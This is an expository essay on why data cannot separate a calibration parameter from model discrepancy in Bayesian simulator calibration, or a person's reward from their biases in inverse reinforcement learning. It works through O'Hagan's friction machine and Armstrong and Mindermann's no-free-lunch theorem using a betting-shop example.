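# Model discrepancy and human bias: two results on what data cannot separate

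## Inferring a hidden quantity through an imperfect model

In statistics and engineering, calibration means estimating unknown numbers inside a computer model from measurements of the real system it describes. In artificial intelligence, inverse reinforcement learning means estimating what a person wants from what the person does. Researchers calibrate models of nuclear accidents, spot welds and the climate. They use inverse reinforcement learning when they want a machine to pursue a human goal that nobody has managed to write down. In both fields, researchers cannot observe the quantity they want directly, and they must infer it without knowing exactly how the model errs, in calibration, or how the person errs, in inverse reinforcement learning.

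### An engineer and an observer

*Inverting an Imperfect Model* (O'Hagan, 2015), a talk on what measurements can teach about physical quantities, gives the example of an engineer who wants to know the efficiency of a machine. The machine turns an amount of effort x into an amount of work y. In an ideal machine y = βx, where β is the efficiency, and its true value is 0.65. The real machine loses work to friction, so y = 0.65x/(1 + 0.05x). The loss is small at an effort of 1, where the machine delivers 0.62 units of work instead of the ideal 0.65, but at an effort of 6 it delivers 3.0 units instead of 3.9. The engineer doesn't know β or the amount of friction. She sees only the work that comes out, so a low reading could mean lower efficiency or more friction.

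Suppose an observer watches a man walk home each evening. The man stops at a betting shop whenever he has cash and walks past whenever he has none. He may enjoy betting, know that he will lose on average, and think the evening worth the money he loses. Or he may get no pleasure from betting, want only the money, and badly overestimate his chances of winning. He would do the same thing every evening in either case, so the observer can't tell which explanation is right by watching him. The difference matters to a friend who wishes him well, because the friend would leave him alone if he enjoys betting but explain the odds if he only wants the money.

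The engineer and the observer each use two unknowns to explain one thing they can observe. The engineer explains a curve by an efficiency and a loss, while the observer explains a pattern of behaviour by a desire and a way of acting on desires.

### The terms of calibration

A simulator is a computer model f(x, θ) that predicts a system's response at input x, given parameters θ. The engineer's simulator is the formula f(x, θ) = θx, where θ is the efficiency β. A climate model is also a simulator, though a far more complex one. The engineer chooses the effort x, but she can't choose θ or measure it directly. θ is therefore a calibration parameter, an unknown she has to estimate by comparing the simulator's output with measurements.

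Li and Xiong (2022), in *Physical Parameter Calibration*, divide calibration parameters into physical ones, which have a meaning in the science behind the simulator, and tuning parameters, whose "true" values are whatever makes the simulator fit best. Efficiency, β, is a physical parameter. O'Hagan defines it as the slope of the machine's real curve at zero effort, where the friction losses vanish, so it keeps its meaning even when the ideal formula fails. A good fit is enough for a tuning parameter, but the value of a physical parameter can be wrong even when the fit is excellent. Nuclear TALENT's *Introduction to discrepancy models*, part of a course for physicists, warns that using a model beyond its limits can turn physical quantities into mere "fitting variables".

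A similar distinction applies in the human case. We can treat the man's desires as tuning parameters if we only want to predict whether he will bet tomorrow, but to help him we need to know what he actually wants.

The discrepancy δ(x) is the difference between reality and the simulator's output at the true parameter value, as a function of the input x. For the machine, it is 0.65x/(1 + 0.05x) − 0.65x, which is about −0.03 at an effort of 1 and −0.9 at an effort of 6. Measurement noise is the instrument's error, which varies between readings even when the effort stays the same. Statisticians usually assume that this error is independent between readings and zero on average. If the engineer averages a thousand readings at an effort of 6, the noise almost disappears, but the shortfall of 0.9 remains.

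Much of the work on calibration is Bayesian, meaning that it expresses uncertainty about an unknown as a probability distribution over its possible values. The prior is the distribution before seeing the data, and the posterior is the distribution afterwards. To get the posterior, the analyst multiplies the prior probability of each value by the probability that this value would have produced the data, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. The engineer might begin by treating every efficiency between 0 and 1 as equally likely and end with nearly all of the probability between 0.5 and 0.6.

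The discrepancy δ also needs a prior, which is harder to supply because δ is a function rather than a number. The usual choice is a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions, so each draw from it is a random curve. Nuclear TALENT's *The KOH and BOH frameworks* describes two settings that govern these curves. The scale sets how far they typically are from zero, and the correlation length sets how quickly they vary. A curve has similar values at two inputs that are closer together than the correlation length, and nearly unrelated values at inputs that are much further apart.

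Suppose the engineer picks a scale of 0.5 and a correlation length of 2. She then gives the discrepancy at any single effort a bell-shaped distribution around zero, with about 95% of the probability between −1 and 1. Under the most common formula for the resemblance, her discrepancies at efforts of 1 and 3 have a correlation of 0.61, and those at efforts of 1 and 7 have a correlation of 0.01. These choices set the discrepancy's rough size and smoothness without assuming a particular shape.

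### The terms of behaviour

The corresponding terms for the observer come from *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017). A state is the situation a person is in at a given moment, such as standing outside the betting shop with twenty pounds. An action is something the person can do in that state, such as going in or walking on. Each action leads to possible next states with certain probabilities. A policy π is a rule that gives the person's action in each state. In this example, "go in if there is cash, otherwise walk on" is a complete policy.

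A reward function R scores states and actions by how much the person wants them. Armstrong and Mindermann let the scores run from −1 to 1. They use the term planner, written p, for the function that turns a reward function into a policy, so that p(R) = π. The planner contains all of the person's rationality and biases. A perfectly rational planner returns the policy that earns the most reward over time. Other planners return the policy of someone who discounts the future too steeply, fears losses more than he values gains, forgets things, or misjudges odds. The man who enjoys betting has a reward for betting and a rational planner, while the man who wants only money has a reward for money and a planner with an inflated estimate of his chances.

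In these terms, inverse reinforcement learning is the inference of R from π. Researchers often prefer learning the reward to copying the behaviour directly. Armstrong and Mindermann say this happens when the machine must do better than the human, work in surroundings where nobody has watched the human act, or pursue a goal that people can inspect. In each case, R must do more than reproduce the observed policy. Most methods infer R by fixing p in advance. They assume that people either choose the best action or are noisily rational, meaning that they choose each action with a probability that grows exponentially with its value, so serious mistakes are rare.

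Armstrong and Mindermann drop that assumption and leave p unknown. But they suppose that the observer already knows the whole policy π and the whole environment, so he can predict every action perfectly and would learn nothing from further watching. He still has to find a compatible pair, which is a planner p and a reward function R with p(R) = π. Likewise, a compatible pair for the machine is a parameter value and a discrepancy, (θ, δ), with f(x, θ) + δ(x) equal to the machine's real output at every effort x.

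### Scarce data, wrong models and non-identifiability

An estimate of a hidden quantity can go wrong in several ways, and some of them look alike from a distance.

A quantity is identifiable if unlimited data of the given kind would determine it uniquely. *The Identification Zoo* (Lewbel, 2018), a survey of the term's many uses in economics, defines it roughly as a quantity we would know if we knew everything about the population the data come from. Lewbel traces the textbook example to Philip Wright, who pointed out in 1915 that an apparent demand curve for pig iron, which oddly sloped upwards, was really a supply curve traced out by shifts in demand. The observed prices and quantities depended on two unknown curves, supply and demand.

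*What can be estimated?* (Maclaren and Nicholson, 2019) defines identifiability as a property of the function that takes a hidden cause h to D(h), the distribution of data it would produce. This function is the forward mapping, from theory to observation, and inference is the attempt to invert it. The hidden cause is identifiable when D(h₁) = D(h₂) implies h₁ = h₂, so that no two causes produce the same distribution. Often only some feature q(h) of the cause is of interest, and that feature is identifiable when D(h₁) = D(h₂) implies q(h₁) = q(h₂). In the engineer's problem, h = (θ, δ) and q(h) = θ, while in the observer's, h = (p, R) and q(h) = R.

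Scarce data is the least serious of the problems. If the machine had no friction, the simulator would be exactly right. Eleven noisy readings would still leave some doubt about the efficiency, but four times as many would roughly halve it, and the engineer could reduce it as far as they liked by taking more. Alsammani (2026), in *A Tutorial on Symbolic Structural Identifiability Analysis of ODE Models in Julia*, calls this a question of practical identifiability, which depends on the amount and quality of the data, and distinguishes it from structural identifiability, which depends on the equations and on what the instruments record. For the observer, scarce data means having followed the man on only three evenings, each the day after payday.

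A wrong model is a worse problem, because more data aggravate it. O'Hagan fitted the ideal formula to readings from the machine with friction, as though the formula were true. The table gives his estimates of β, with posterior standard deviations in brackets.

| Number of readings | Efforts from 0.1 to 2 | Efforts from 0.1 to 4 | Efforts from 2 to 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.549 (0.063) | 0.562 (0.029) | 0.533 (0.023) |
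| 31 | 0.656 (0.038) | 0.570 (0.017) | 0.529 (0.011) |
| 91 | 0.611 (0.021) | 0.571 (0.012) | 0.528 (0.007) |
| Unlimited | 0.605 (0) | 0.565 (0) | 0.529 (0) |

The true value is 0.65. In the right-hand column, the estimate from 91 readings is more than seventeen standard deviations too low. The one close estimate, 0.656, is close by luck, and further readings at the same efforts move it away again. Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan (2014), who studied the same machine, describe such estimates as biased and over-confident. The bottom row does show a warning sign, because the estimate changes with the range of efforts at which the engineer took her readings, and a real constant of the machine should not. An engineer who had used only one range would not see this change.

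The observer makes the same kind of error if he assumes the man is noisily rational when the man actually wants only money and misjudges the odds. A noisily rational man who wanted only money would enter the betting shop occasionally, by accident. This man goes in whenever he can, so the observer concludes that he loves betting and becomes surer with each further evening. Systematic mistakes, unlike random ones, do not average out over time, and Armstrong and Mindermann note that repeated poor choices mislead any inference that treats mistakes as noise.

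Non-identifiability is a different problem, and it can occur even when the model is correct and the data are plentiful. A simple example is the equation x + y = 10, where x and y are now just two numbers. The pairs 3 and 7, 10 and 0, and −90 and 100 all satisfy it. If an instrument measures the sum with some noise, enough readings will determine the sum to any desired precision but leave x as uncertain as it was before the first reading. An equal decrease in y can offset any increase in x, which statisticians call confounding. Alsammani makes the general point that a combination of parameters, like this sum, can be identifiable when its parts are not.

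A Bayesian analysis of the same equation still gives an answer for x, but that answer depends on the priors. If y has a bell-shaped prior centered on zero with a standard deviation of 1, and x has a flat prior, then once the readings have fixed the sum at 10, the posterior for x is a bell curve centered on 10 with a standard deviation of 1. More readings don't narrow it. The estimate for x equals the whole sum because of the choice of priors, and swapping them would assign the whole sum to y instead.

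This also shows why a wide posterior is ambiguous. *A comparative study of simulation-based inference methods for epidemic models* describes posteriors that stay broad or flat because the data are too few or too noisy, but a posterior from a non-identifiable model can look much like one of these. Adding data of the same kind distinguishes the two. If the data were merely scarce, the posterior keeps narrowing around the true value, whereas under non-identifiability it stops narrowing while it still has some width. Under a wrong model, the posterior typically narrows around a false value.

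Even an identifiable quantity may be impossible to estimate in practice. Maclaren and Nicholson show that even when the forward mapping never sends two causes to the same data, inverting it can be unstable, so that a tiny error in the data causes a large error in the estimate. If a quantity is not identifiable, no amount of the same kind of data will determine it, and any definite answer relies on something besides the data.

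### Two questions

A wrong model is dangerous for both the engineer and the observer, and the honest response is to include its error in the analysis as a second unknown. Kennedy and O'Hagan (2001) did this for simulators in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models* by writing each measurement as simulator output plus discrepancy plus noise. Armstrong and Mindermann did it for people by treating the planner as unknown, and they proved a no-free-lunch theorem about the consequences. In both cases, the worry is that adding a second unknown creates a problem like x + y = 10, which many pairs of values solve equally well.

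The two cases are similar, but it is less clear that they share exactly the same problem. A discrepancy is added to a simulator's output, whereas a planner takes a reward function and turns it into an object of another type. So one question is whether a single proposition yields both the result about simulators and the result about people, once we specify the hidden causes and how they combine.

The other, practical question is which statistical remedies for confounding between parameter and discrepancy would still work if the simulator were a theory of how a person plans and the unknown parameter were what the person wants. Statisticians have worked on this confounding since 2001 and have tried better priors, redefining the target as the best-fitting value, restricting the form of the error, and taking a different kind of measurement.

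## How a discrepancy term absorbs the calibration parameter

### The model of 2001

Analysts used to calibrate a simulator by adjusting its parameters until its output matched the measurements, then predict with the fitted values. Kennedy and O'Hagan called this ad hoc. They wanted predictions to account for the uncertainty in the fitted values, which the old method treated as known, and for any gap that remains between the data and the simulator even at its best fit. Their examples were a radiation release at Tomsk and a simulated nuclear accident, where a forecaster needs to know how wrong the forecast might be.

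They wrote each measurement z, taken at input x, as

z = f(x, θ) + δ(x) + noise.

O'Hagan later gave two reasons for including δ. It accounts for a source of uncertainty that the older method left out, and it guards against over-fitting θ, which means pushing θ away from its true value to make up for something the simulator lacks.

O'Hagan's talk has an example of over-fitting with two parameters. An object placed in a hot medium heats up, then cools as the medium cools. The simulator gives its temperature at time t as θ₁t·exp(−θ₂t), but the real temperature follows a different curve. The true initial heating rate θ₁ is 10, and the true cooling parameter θ₂ is 0.413. Fitting the simulator without δ to 91 readings between times 0.4 and 4 gives a θ₂ of 0.401, which is about right. But it gives a θ₁ of 12.77 with a standard deviation of 0.19, almost fifteen standard deviations too high. With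 91 readings between times 0.1 and 1, θ₁ is closer, at 10.57, but θ₂ drops to 0.159. Someone with only one of these sets of readings could not tell which parameter to trust.

The original equation also multiplied the simulator by an unknown constant ρ. According to Sung and Tuo's *A review on computer model calibration*, most later work sets ρ to 1. The engineer's machine shows one reason to do so. Its simulator is θx, so only the product ρθ would affect the output. An efficiency of 0.65 with ρ = 1 would fit exactly as well as one of 1.3 with ρ = 0.5.

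When a simulator takes hours to run, Kennedy and O'Hagan replace it with an emulator, a fast statistical approximation that is itself a Gaussian process. Sung and Tuo warn that fitting the emulator and the discrepancy together can itself cause confounding. The machine's simulator is a one-line formula and needs no emulator, so any confounding there comes from δ alone.

The last part of the model is the Gaussian process prior on δ. In *A Review of Bayesian Surrogate Modeling for High-Dimensional Computer Simulations*, Collins, Huerta and colleagues (2026) describe such a process by a covariance function, which contains the scale and the correlation length, and a mean function, which gives the average at each input. The 2001 paper used a linear mean, as Sung and Tuo note, but O'Hagan's analysis of the machine sets the mean to zero. This means the engineer initially believes the machine is as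 likely to beat the ideal formula as to fall short of it.

This prior changes how much a run of similar misfits counts against a value of θ. Without δ, the misfits z − f(x, θ) are independent noise. If twenty neighbouring readings all lie below the line θx, that value of θ becomes very improbable, just as twenty tails in a row would make a fair coin improbable. A smooth error curve that is negative at one effort is probably negative nearby, so with δ in the model, neighbouring misfits tend to be alike and the twenty low readings count against that θ little more than one would.

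### A perfect fit for every parameter value

Marmin and Filippone (2018), in *Variational Calibration of Computer Models*, report that the issue of identifiability came up as early as the published discussion of the paper, *Comments on ‘Bayesian calibration of mathematical models’* (Wynn, Brown and colleagues, 2001). They attribute it to over-parameterization, meaning that the model has so many unknowns that an analyst can confuse the effect of the calibration parameter with that of the discrepancy.

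The proof takes one line. Call the machine's real output r(x). For any θ whatever, set

δ(x) = r(x) − f(x, θ).

Setting δ(x) = r(x) − f(x, θ) gives f(x, θ) + δ(x) = r(x) at every x, so the fit is perfect. The argument requires only that the simulator's output can be subtracted from reality, so it holds for a climate model as well as for a straight line.

For the machine, r(x) = 0.65x/(1 + x/20). The table shows the discrepancy that each efficiency requires.

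| Efficiency θ | δ at effort 1 | δ at effort 2 | δ at effort 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.62 | 1.18 | 2.17 |
| 0.45 | 0.17 | 0.28 | 0.37 |
| 0.55 | 0.07 | 0.08 | −0.03 |
| 0.65 (true) | −0.03 | −0.12 | −0.43 |
| 1 | −0.38 | −0.82 | −1.83 |

Each row is a compatible pair of θ and discrepancy. In the top row the simulator contributes nothing and the discrepancy accounts for all of r(x). In the bottom row the ideal machine would lose no effort, and friction accounts for the whole shortfall. O'Hagan points out that with unlimited readings the engineer would learn r(x) exactly within the range of her efforts but still not learn θ, which "could in principle be anything".

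The equation also leaves open what θ stands for. UQ4COVID's *Uncertainty quantification (UQ) glossary* defines δ as the error at the true parameter value, which the row for 0.65 gives for the machine. The summary of the 2001 paper refers instead to the discrepancy that remains at "even the best-fitting parameter values". For efforts from 0.1 to 4, the best-fit value is 0.565, which leaves a discrepancy of only −0.09 at an effort of 4. Both readings satisfy the equation, so writing it down does not specify which one the analyst means to estimate.

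### The simple machine, with and without a discrepancy

In practice the engineer gives δ a prior, which makes some rows of the table more probable than others. O'Hagan's talk describes what then happens to the efficiency estimate, using results from his study with Brynjarsdottir.

For efforts from 0.1 to 4, more readings without the discrepancy term δ had only made the engineer surer of an efficiency that was too low. When O'Hagan added δ with a zero-mean Gaussian process prior, the posterior became much broader and no longer got worse as the readings accumulated. But it still missed the true efficiency of 0.65, and more readings did not make it more precise. O'Hagan remarks that a wider posterior has a better chance of covering the true value but "is not very helpful".

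O'Hagan plots these posteriors as curves but gives no numbers. A separate calculation, not from his talk or the 2014 study, gives an idea of the sizes involved. Suppose the engineer gives δ a scale of 0.5 and lets the correlation between its values at two efforts a distance d apart fall off as exp(−d/2). Collins and colleagues list this exponential form among the common choices. It allows rougher curves than the most popular one and makes the arithmetic easy. Suppose also that she has a flat prior on the efficiency and that her instrument's noise has a standard deviation of 0.25, about what O'Hagan's results imply. The estimates in the right-hand column of the table are averages over the noise.

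| Number of readings | Without δ (O'Hagan) | With δ (separate calculation) |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.562 (0.029) | 0.551 (0.128) |
| 91 | 0.571 (0.012) | 0.550 (0.124) |
| Unlimited | 0.565 (0) | 0.549 (0.120) |

Without δ, going from 11 readings to 91 more than halves the standard deviation. With δ, the standard deviation falls by about 3%, and even unlimited readings would leave it at 0.120. The true value is now less than one standard deviation from the estimate, so the engineer is no longer confidently wrong, but 0.45 is just as close to the estimate on the other side. Her 95% interval from 91 readings is 0.31 to 0.79, a range she could probably have guessed before measuring anything.

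### How the two unknowns trade off

A Bayesian analysis of the machine produces a joint posterior, which assigns a probability to each combination of an efficiency and a discrepancy curve. The readings fix the sum θx + δ(x). If the engineer raises θ by 0.1, she can keep the same fit by lowering δ by 0.1 at effort 1, by 0.2 at effort 2 and by 0.4 at effort 4. The plausible combinations therefore lie along a narrow ridge. O'Hagan describes this as a strong correlation between θ and δ(x), caused by the many equally good fits.

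In the calculation with unlimited readings, the ridge has no thickness. The standard deviation is 0.12 for θ and four times as much, 0.48, for δ at an effort of 4, but their combined prediction of the work done at that effort has no uncertainty.

Her position along the ridge depends on the priors. Suppose she has taken so many readings at each effort that the noise has averaged out, and she knows r at all of them. Bayes' rule then reduces to

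posterior of θ ∝ prior of θ × prior density of the curve r(x) − f(x, θ).

The last factor is the prior probability density she gave to the discrepancy that θ would require. The readings determine the required discrepancy curve for each θ, and her prior determines the density of that curve. In this example the density is highest for an efficiency near 0.55, because the required discrepancy then stays within 0.09 of zero from 0 to 4. The true efficiency requires a curve that is always negative and keeps falling, which is less probable under a prior centred on zero.

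Her choice of scale for δ also determines the width of the posterior. With unlimited readings, the standard deviation of the efficiency in this example is always 0.24 times that scale, so a scale of 0.5 gives 0.12. If she had trusted the ideal formula more and picked 0.05, she would have got an estimate of 0.549 with a standard deviation of 0.012, and the true value would be more than eight standard deviations away. She would be about as confidently wrong as if she had left δ out. *General Bayesian L^{2} calibration of mathematical models* (2021) makes the related point that under the Kennedy–O'Hagan approach, the parameter value being estimated depends on the covariance function chosen for δ.

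Large simulators make this worse. O'Hagan notes that they often have many parameters, some nearly redundant, so quite different settings produce almost the same output even without a discrepancy term. Modellers sometimes call this equifinality. The ridge then extends in several directions, and again only the priors distinguish the points along it.

### When the confounding is mild

The one-line proof needs the freedom to set δ to any curve at all. If the engineer can rule out some curves, the proof may fail. Two pairs, (θ, δ) and (θ′, δ′), reproduce the same reality exactly when

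f(x, θ) − f(x, θ′) = δ′(x) − δ(x) at every x.

θ is identifiable if the difference between two distinct simulator curves never equals the difference between two permitted discrepancies. This condition depends on the shapes δ can take, not on how many unknown parameters it has.

The machine's simulator draws straight lines through the origin, and the difference between two such lines is also a straight line through the origin. Suppose the engineer assumes that friction takes a fixed share of the effort, so that δ(x) = −cx. With only one unknown number, c, this discrepancy is about as inflexible as one can be. But the machine's output is then (θ − c)x, so θ and c are completely confounded, and she can learn only θ − c from readings of any kind.

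Suppose she instead assumes that friction grows with the square of the effort, so that δ(x) = −cx². This discrepancy also has one unknown number, but no straight line through the origin can match it, so accurate readings at just two different efforts would determine both θ and c. With unlimited readings spread evenly over efforts from 0 to 4, least squares gives an efficiency of 0.642, much closer to the true value than the 0.565 she would get without δ. The remaining error of 0.008 arises because the real loss is not exactly quadratic.

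Even so, including δ makes her estimate of θ less precise. Over that range a quadratic loss looks much like a proportional one, so the standard deviation of θ is four times what it would be without δ. With 91 readings and the same noise as before, it is about 0.045. At efforts between 4 and 6, where the two kinds of loss look even more alike, it would be nine times as large as without δ. But this uncertainty shrinks as she takes more readings, so her problem is now the ordinary one of scarce data.

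To get this far, she had to know something about friction that she could not have learned from the readings. If she had wrongly assumed a fixed share, she could have fit the readings perfectly without discovering the mistake. Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan say that only meaningful priors will resolve the confounding. For the machine, O'Hagan suggests a discrepancy that is zero at zero effort and becomes more negative as effort increases.

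Confounding can also look mild because the simulator happens to be right. *Computer Model Calibration or Tuning in Practice* proves that, as data accumulate, maximum likelihood will find values of the calibration parameter that make the simulator unbiased, if such values exist. If a machine has no friction and its output is exactly 0.65x, the method will settle on 0.65, which is the machine's efficiency. But if a machine has an efficiency of 0.70 and a drive belt that wastes 0.05 units of work for every unit of effort, its output is also 0.65x, and the method will again settle on 0.65. No measurement could settle whether the belt's loss should count towards the machine's efficiency. O'Hagan settles it by defining efficiency as the slope of the real curve at zero effort, which counts the belt as part of the machine.

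Whether this is a problem depends on what the calibration parameter is for. In an example about spot welds, the same paper finds that "agonizing" over the parameter's value makes little difference to the accuracy of predictions. If the parameter is only there for tuning, any point on the ridge will do, at least within the range of the data. But an engineer who wants to know the efficiency itself still needs the parameter's true value.

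### How statisticians regard the problem now

Practitioners were slow to account for the confounding. Sixteen years after the original paper, Wong, Storlie and Lee (2017), in *A Frequentist Approach to Computer Model Calibration*, still described the identifiability issue as "fundamentally important (but often ignored)". By then, Tuo and Wu (2016) had analyzed the problem theoretically. Marmin and Filippone credit them with proving that a simplified version of the Kennedy–O'Hagan model is inconsistent, and Sung and Tuo call their work the first theoretical description of the problem.

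Recent reviews treat the confounding as a known property of a model that people continue to use. Sung and Tuo say that the model's flexibility "often renders parameter estimation unidentifiable", and much of their review covers attempts to deal with this. Smyl (2025), in *Implicit and explicit treatments of model error in numerical simulation*, calls such discrepancy models standard for calibrating complex simulators, but warns that a discrepancy with too much freedom can "soak up" variation that would otherwise be informative about θ. The ways he lists to reduce the confounding include measuring several outputs or operating conditions, giving the discrepancy a more structured prior, and calibrating for prediction instead of to recover the parameter.

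Statisticians have good reason to keep δ. In the column of estimates without it, the standard deviation shrinks towards zero around a wrong number. In *UQ and Inverting Imperfect Models*, a later version of his talk, O'Hagan (2016) complained that applied mathematicians who study the uncertainty of simulators made no allowance for errors in a model's structure. An engineer who includes δ at least learns that her readings leave the efficiency uncertain, although how uncertain depends on the scale she chose herself.

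The reviewers also disagree about what θ is, often without saying so. Smyl's basic equation contains a "true" parameter, as O'Hagan's does. Sung and Tuo describe the goal as finding the value that brings the simulator's output closest to the real process, which for the machine differs from the true value. Wong and colleagues address the confounding with a new, identifiable parameterization, while Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan keep the physical parameter and ask for better prior knowledge of the error.

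## Why behaviour does not determine a person's biases and reward

The engineer could know her machine's output at every level of effort and still not know its efficiency. The observer who follows the betting man home has a similar problem, because the man's behaviour does not determine his biases and reward. Armstrong and Mindermann proved this in a paper for NeurIPS 2018, a large machine-learning conference.

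Armstrong and Mindermann assume an observer who knows the whole environment and the man's whole policy, including what he would do in states he may never reach, such as having won the lottery. If the observer still fails to find the right compatible pair, a lack of data can't be the reason. They also assume that the man always does the same thing in the same state. This is a mild restriction, because a state can include everything that has happened to him so far.

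### Every reward fits every policy

Theorem 1 of the paper has two parts. For every policy π and every reward function R, some planner p gives p(R) = π. For every planner p that can produce a policy π, some reward function R gives p(R) = π.

To prove the first part, let p be the planner that returns π for every reward function. Then p(R) = π for the chosen R. The second part only restates what it means for a planner to be able to produce π. Armstrong and Mindermann call the whole argument a "trivial proof".

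The man's behaviour therefore places no restriction on his reward function. It excludes only the planners that never return his policy, and a small example shows how rare these are. Suppose there are two states, having cash and having none, and two actions, going into the betting shop and walking on. There are then four possible policies. If each action in each state scores −1, 0 or 1, there are 3⁴ = 81 reward functions. A planner assigns one of the four policies to each reward function, so there are 4⁸¹ planners, or about 6 × 10⁴⁸. Learning the man's complete policy excludes about one planner in 13 billion.

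Each of the 81 reward functions is compatible with exactly a quarter of the planners. If the observer thinks all planners equally likely, whatever the reward, his probabilities for the reward functions will be the same after learning the policy as before. Armstrong and Mindermann express the general point as a formula:

P(π | R) = Σₚ P(π | R, p) P(p).

The left side is the probability of the behaviour given the reward, which any Bayesian inference about the reward needs. The observer cannot compute it without P(p), his prior over planners.

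The 2017 blog post *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever* set out the argument before the paper did. A reader suggested in a comment that if the list of compatible pairs was finite, the observer would still have learned something about what the person values. The reply was that the planner in the proof is compatible with every reward function, so they all stay on the list.

### Three degenerate pairs

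Some compatible pairs need no knowledge of the man beyond his policy. Armstrong and Mindermann build three of them from a few simple parts.

The indifferent planner from the proof returns π for every reward function. The greedy planner picks the action with the highest immediate score in the current state. The reward function R_π gives a score of 1 to the action that π prescribes in each state and 0 to any other action. The negative of a planner p, written −p, returns for each reward function R the policy that p returns for −R, so −p(R) = p(−R). The negative of the greedy planner therefore picks the action with the lowest immediate score.

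The table applies these to the betting man, who goes in when he has cash and walks on when he has none. In this example, he has cash whenever he was paid that day, whatever he did the evening before, so the best action for tonight is also the best in the long run. The first two rows give the ordinary explanations of his behaviour, with invented numbers, and the last three give the degenerate pairs.

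| Explanation | Cash, go in | Cash, walk on | No cash, go in | No cash, walk on | How the planner chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enjoys betting | 0.5 | 0 | −0.1 | 0 | Highest score |
| Wants money, misjudges odds | −0.5 | 0 | −0.1 | 0 | Adds 0.6 to "cash, go in", then highest score |
| Indifferent | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Always returns the observed policy |
| Greedy | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Highest score |
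| Reversed | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | Lowest score |

All five rows produce the same behaviour. In the indifferent pair, the man has no desires, and the planner alone explains what he does. In the greedy pair, the reward alone explains it, because he wants to do exactly what he does and never makes a mistake. In the reversed pair, he wants the opposite of what he does, so he fails every time and loses a point each evening by his own standards.

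A machine built to help him would act differently depending on which pair it assumed. With the indifferent pair, it would have no reason to do anything. With the greedy pair, it would protect all his habits, including the ones he regrets. With the reversed pair, it would keep him out of the shop when he has cash and send him in when he has none.

The ordinary explanations can also be reversed. If (p, R) is compatible with a policy, so is (−p, −R), because the two minus signs cancel. For example, if a man's betting can be explained by saying that he enjoys it and chooses well, it can also be explained by saying that he hates it and reliably chooses what he hates.

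### Why more environments do not help

Researchers already knew that several reward functions can explain the same behaviour, even when people plan well. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys work in economics and machine learning that infers preferences by assuming that people maximise expected reward. This ambiguity arises in both fields. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) sorted its causes into two kinds.

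Amin and Singh call one kind of ambiguity representational. Suppose an agent assigns rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 to four states. Subtracting 1 and dividing by 3 gives 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, and an agent that plans perfectly behaves the same with either set in every environment. The two sets differ only in scale and starting point, which does not matter for a machine that only has to choose actions. Amin and Singh also count the constant reward function as representational. Any behaviour is optimal for an agent that values all states equally, so no experiment can rule out a constant reward function.

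The other kind is experimental and arises when the observer has seen too few environments. In one example, an agent in a maze always takes the shortest route to a square x. It may care only about x, or it may also get a smaller reward from a square y along the way. The observer can find out by moving the walls. If the agent settles at y when y is four steps away and x is eleven, then y is worth something to it, and the observer can estimate how much from the distances.

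Amin and Singh show how much an observer can learn about an agent's rewards if he can design any environment. He first finds the best state by making the agent choose between pairs of states and keeping the winners, then finds the worst in the same way. For each remaining state, he offers a choice between staying there and a gamble between the best and worst states. By adjusting the odds until the agent is indifferent, he learns where that state falls on the scale from worst to best. One environment can test many states at once, so the number of environments grows only with the logarithm of the number of states and of the precision. For 100 states and a precision of 0.01, about 21 environments are enough. By contrast, in their simulations with 100-square mazes and rewards of up to 10, the best method that used a single maze misjudged the reward of at least one square by more than 5.

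The procedure requires an agent that plans perfectly. Suppose the observer instead applies it to an agent with rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1 that always picks the worst option available. He would mistake the worst state for the best and infer the reverse of the agent's true preference in every gamble. He would therefore estimate the rewards as 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0, and observing the agent in more environments would only make these wrong estimates more precise.

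Armstrong and Mindermann therefore add a third kind of ambiguity, which arises when the observer doesn't know how rational the person is. Observing the person in more environments doesn't remove it, because the planner can respond to the environment as well as to the reward. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) write the person's policy in environment w as D(w, r), where D is the planner and r the reward. For any other reward r′, the observer can define a planner D′ that returns the policy the person followed in each environment, so that D′(w, r′) = D(w, r) for every w. Each new environment makes D′ longer to write down, but r′ remains possible.

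For example, suppose a friend pins the true odds to the door of the betting shop and the man stops going in. He may have wanted money all along and misjudged his chances, as most people would conclude, or he may love betting and be easily talked out of things he loves. His response rules out some pairs of bias and reward, such as one in which he loves betting and always does what he loves, but it does not rule out that he loves betting.

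A planner like D′ can behave in unrelated ways in different environments, and people presumably don't. Shah and colleagues therefore consider assuming that a person plans in the same way in similar environments. This excludes many of the artificial planners, but not the reversed one. Someone who minimises −r acts exactly like someone who maximises the reward r, and also plans in the same way in every environment. Shah and colleagues call this "very bad", since a machine that accepted the reversed pair would pursue the worst possible outcome for the person.

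### What a wrong reward can cost

Suppose the man lets a machine decide each evening whether he goes in or walks on. The machine's regret is the value he loses by its policy compared with the best one, measured by his true reward:

Reg(π, R) = V*(R) − V(π, R),

where V(π, R) is the total reward that policy π can expect to earn and V*(R) is the most that any policy can.

If the machine always sends him in, it may be wrong every time. One reward function compatible with his behaviour gives −1 to going in and 1 to walking on. Under it, he scores 2 points an evening less than he could, which is the largest possible loss when scores lie between −1 and 1. Any other fixed rule has the same problem, because some reward function makes every one of its choices a mistake. The machine can limit the loss by tossing a coin. Its average score is then halfway between the scores of the two actions, so it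 is never more than 1 point an evening short of the better one.

The coin toss cuts the worst case in half, and in general no policy can guarantee more than that. The proof comes from Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, who studied machines that observe their rewards through a faulty channel. One of their examples is a household robot whose reward sensor short-circuits in the shower and reports the maximum reward. The robot doesn't know whether the shower is really that good or the sensor is wrong, and it could ask the same question about the reward it observes for baking cakes. Armstrong and Mindermann apply the result to people, whose behaviour is a distorted version of what perfect planning would produce. For any policy π,

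max over R of Reg(π, R) ≥ ½ × max over π′ and R of Reg(π′, R).

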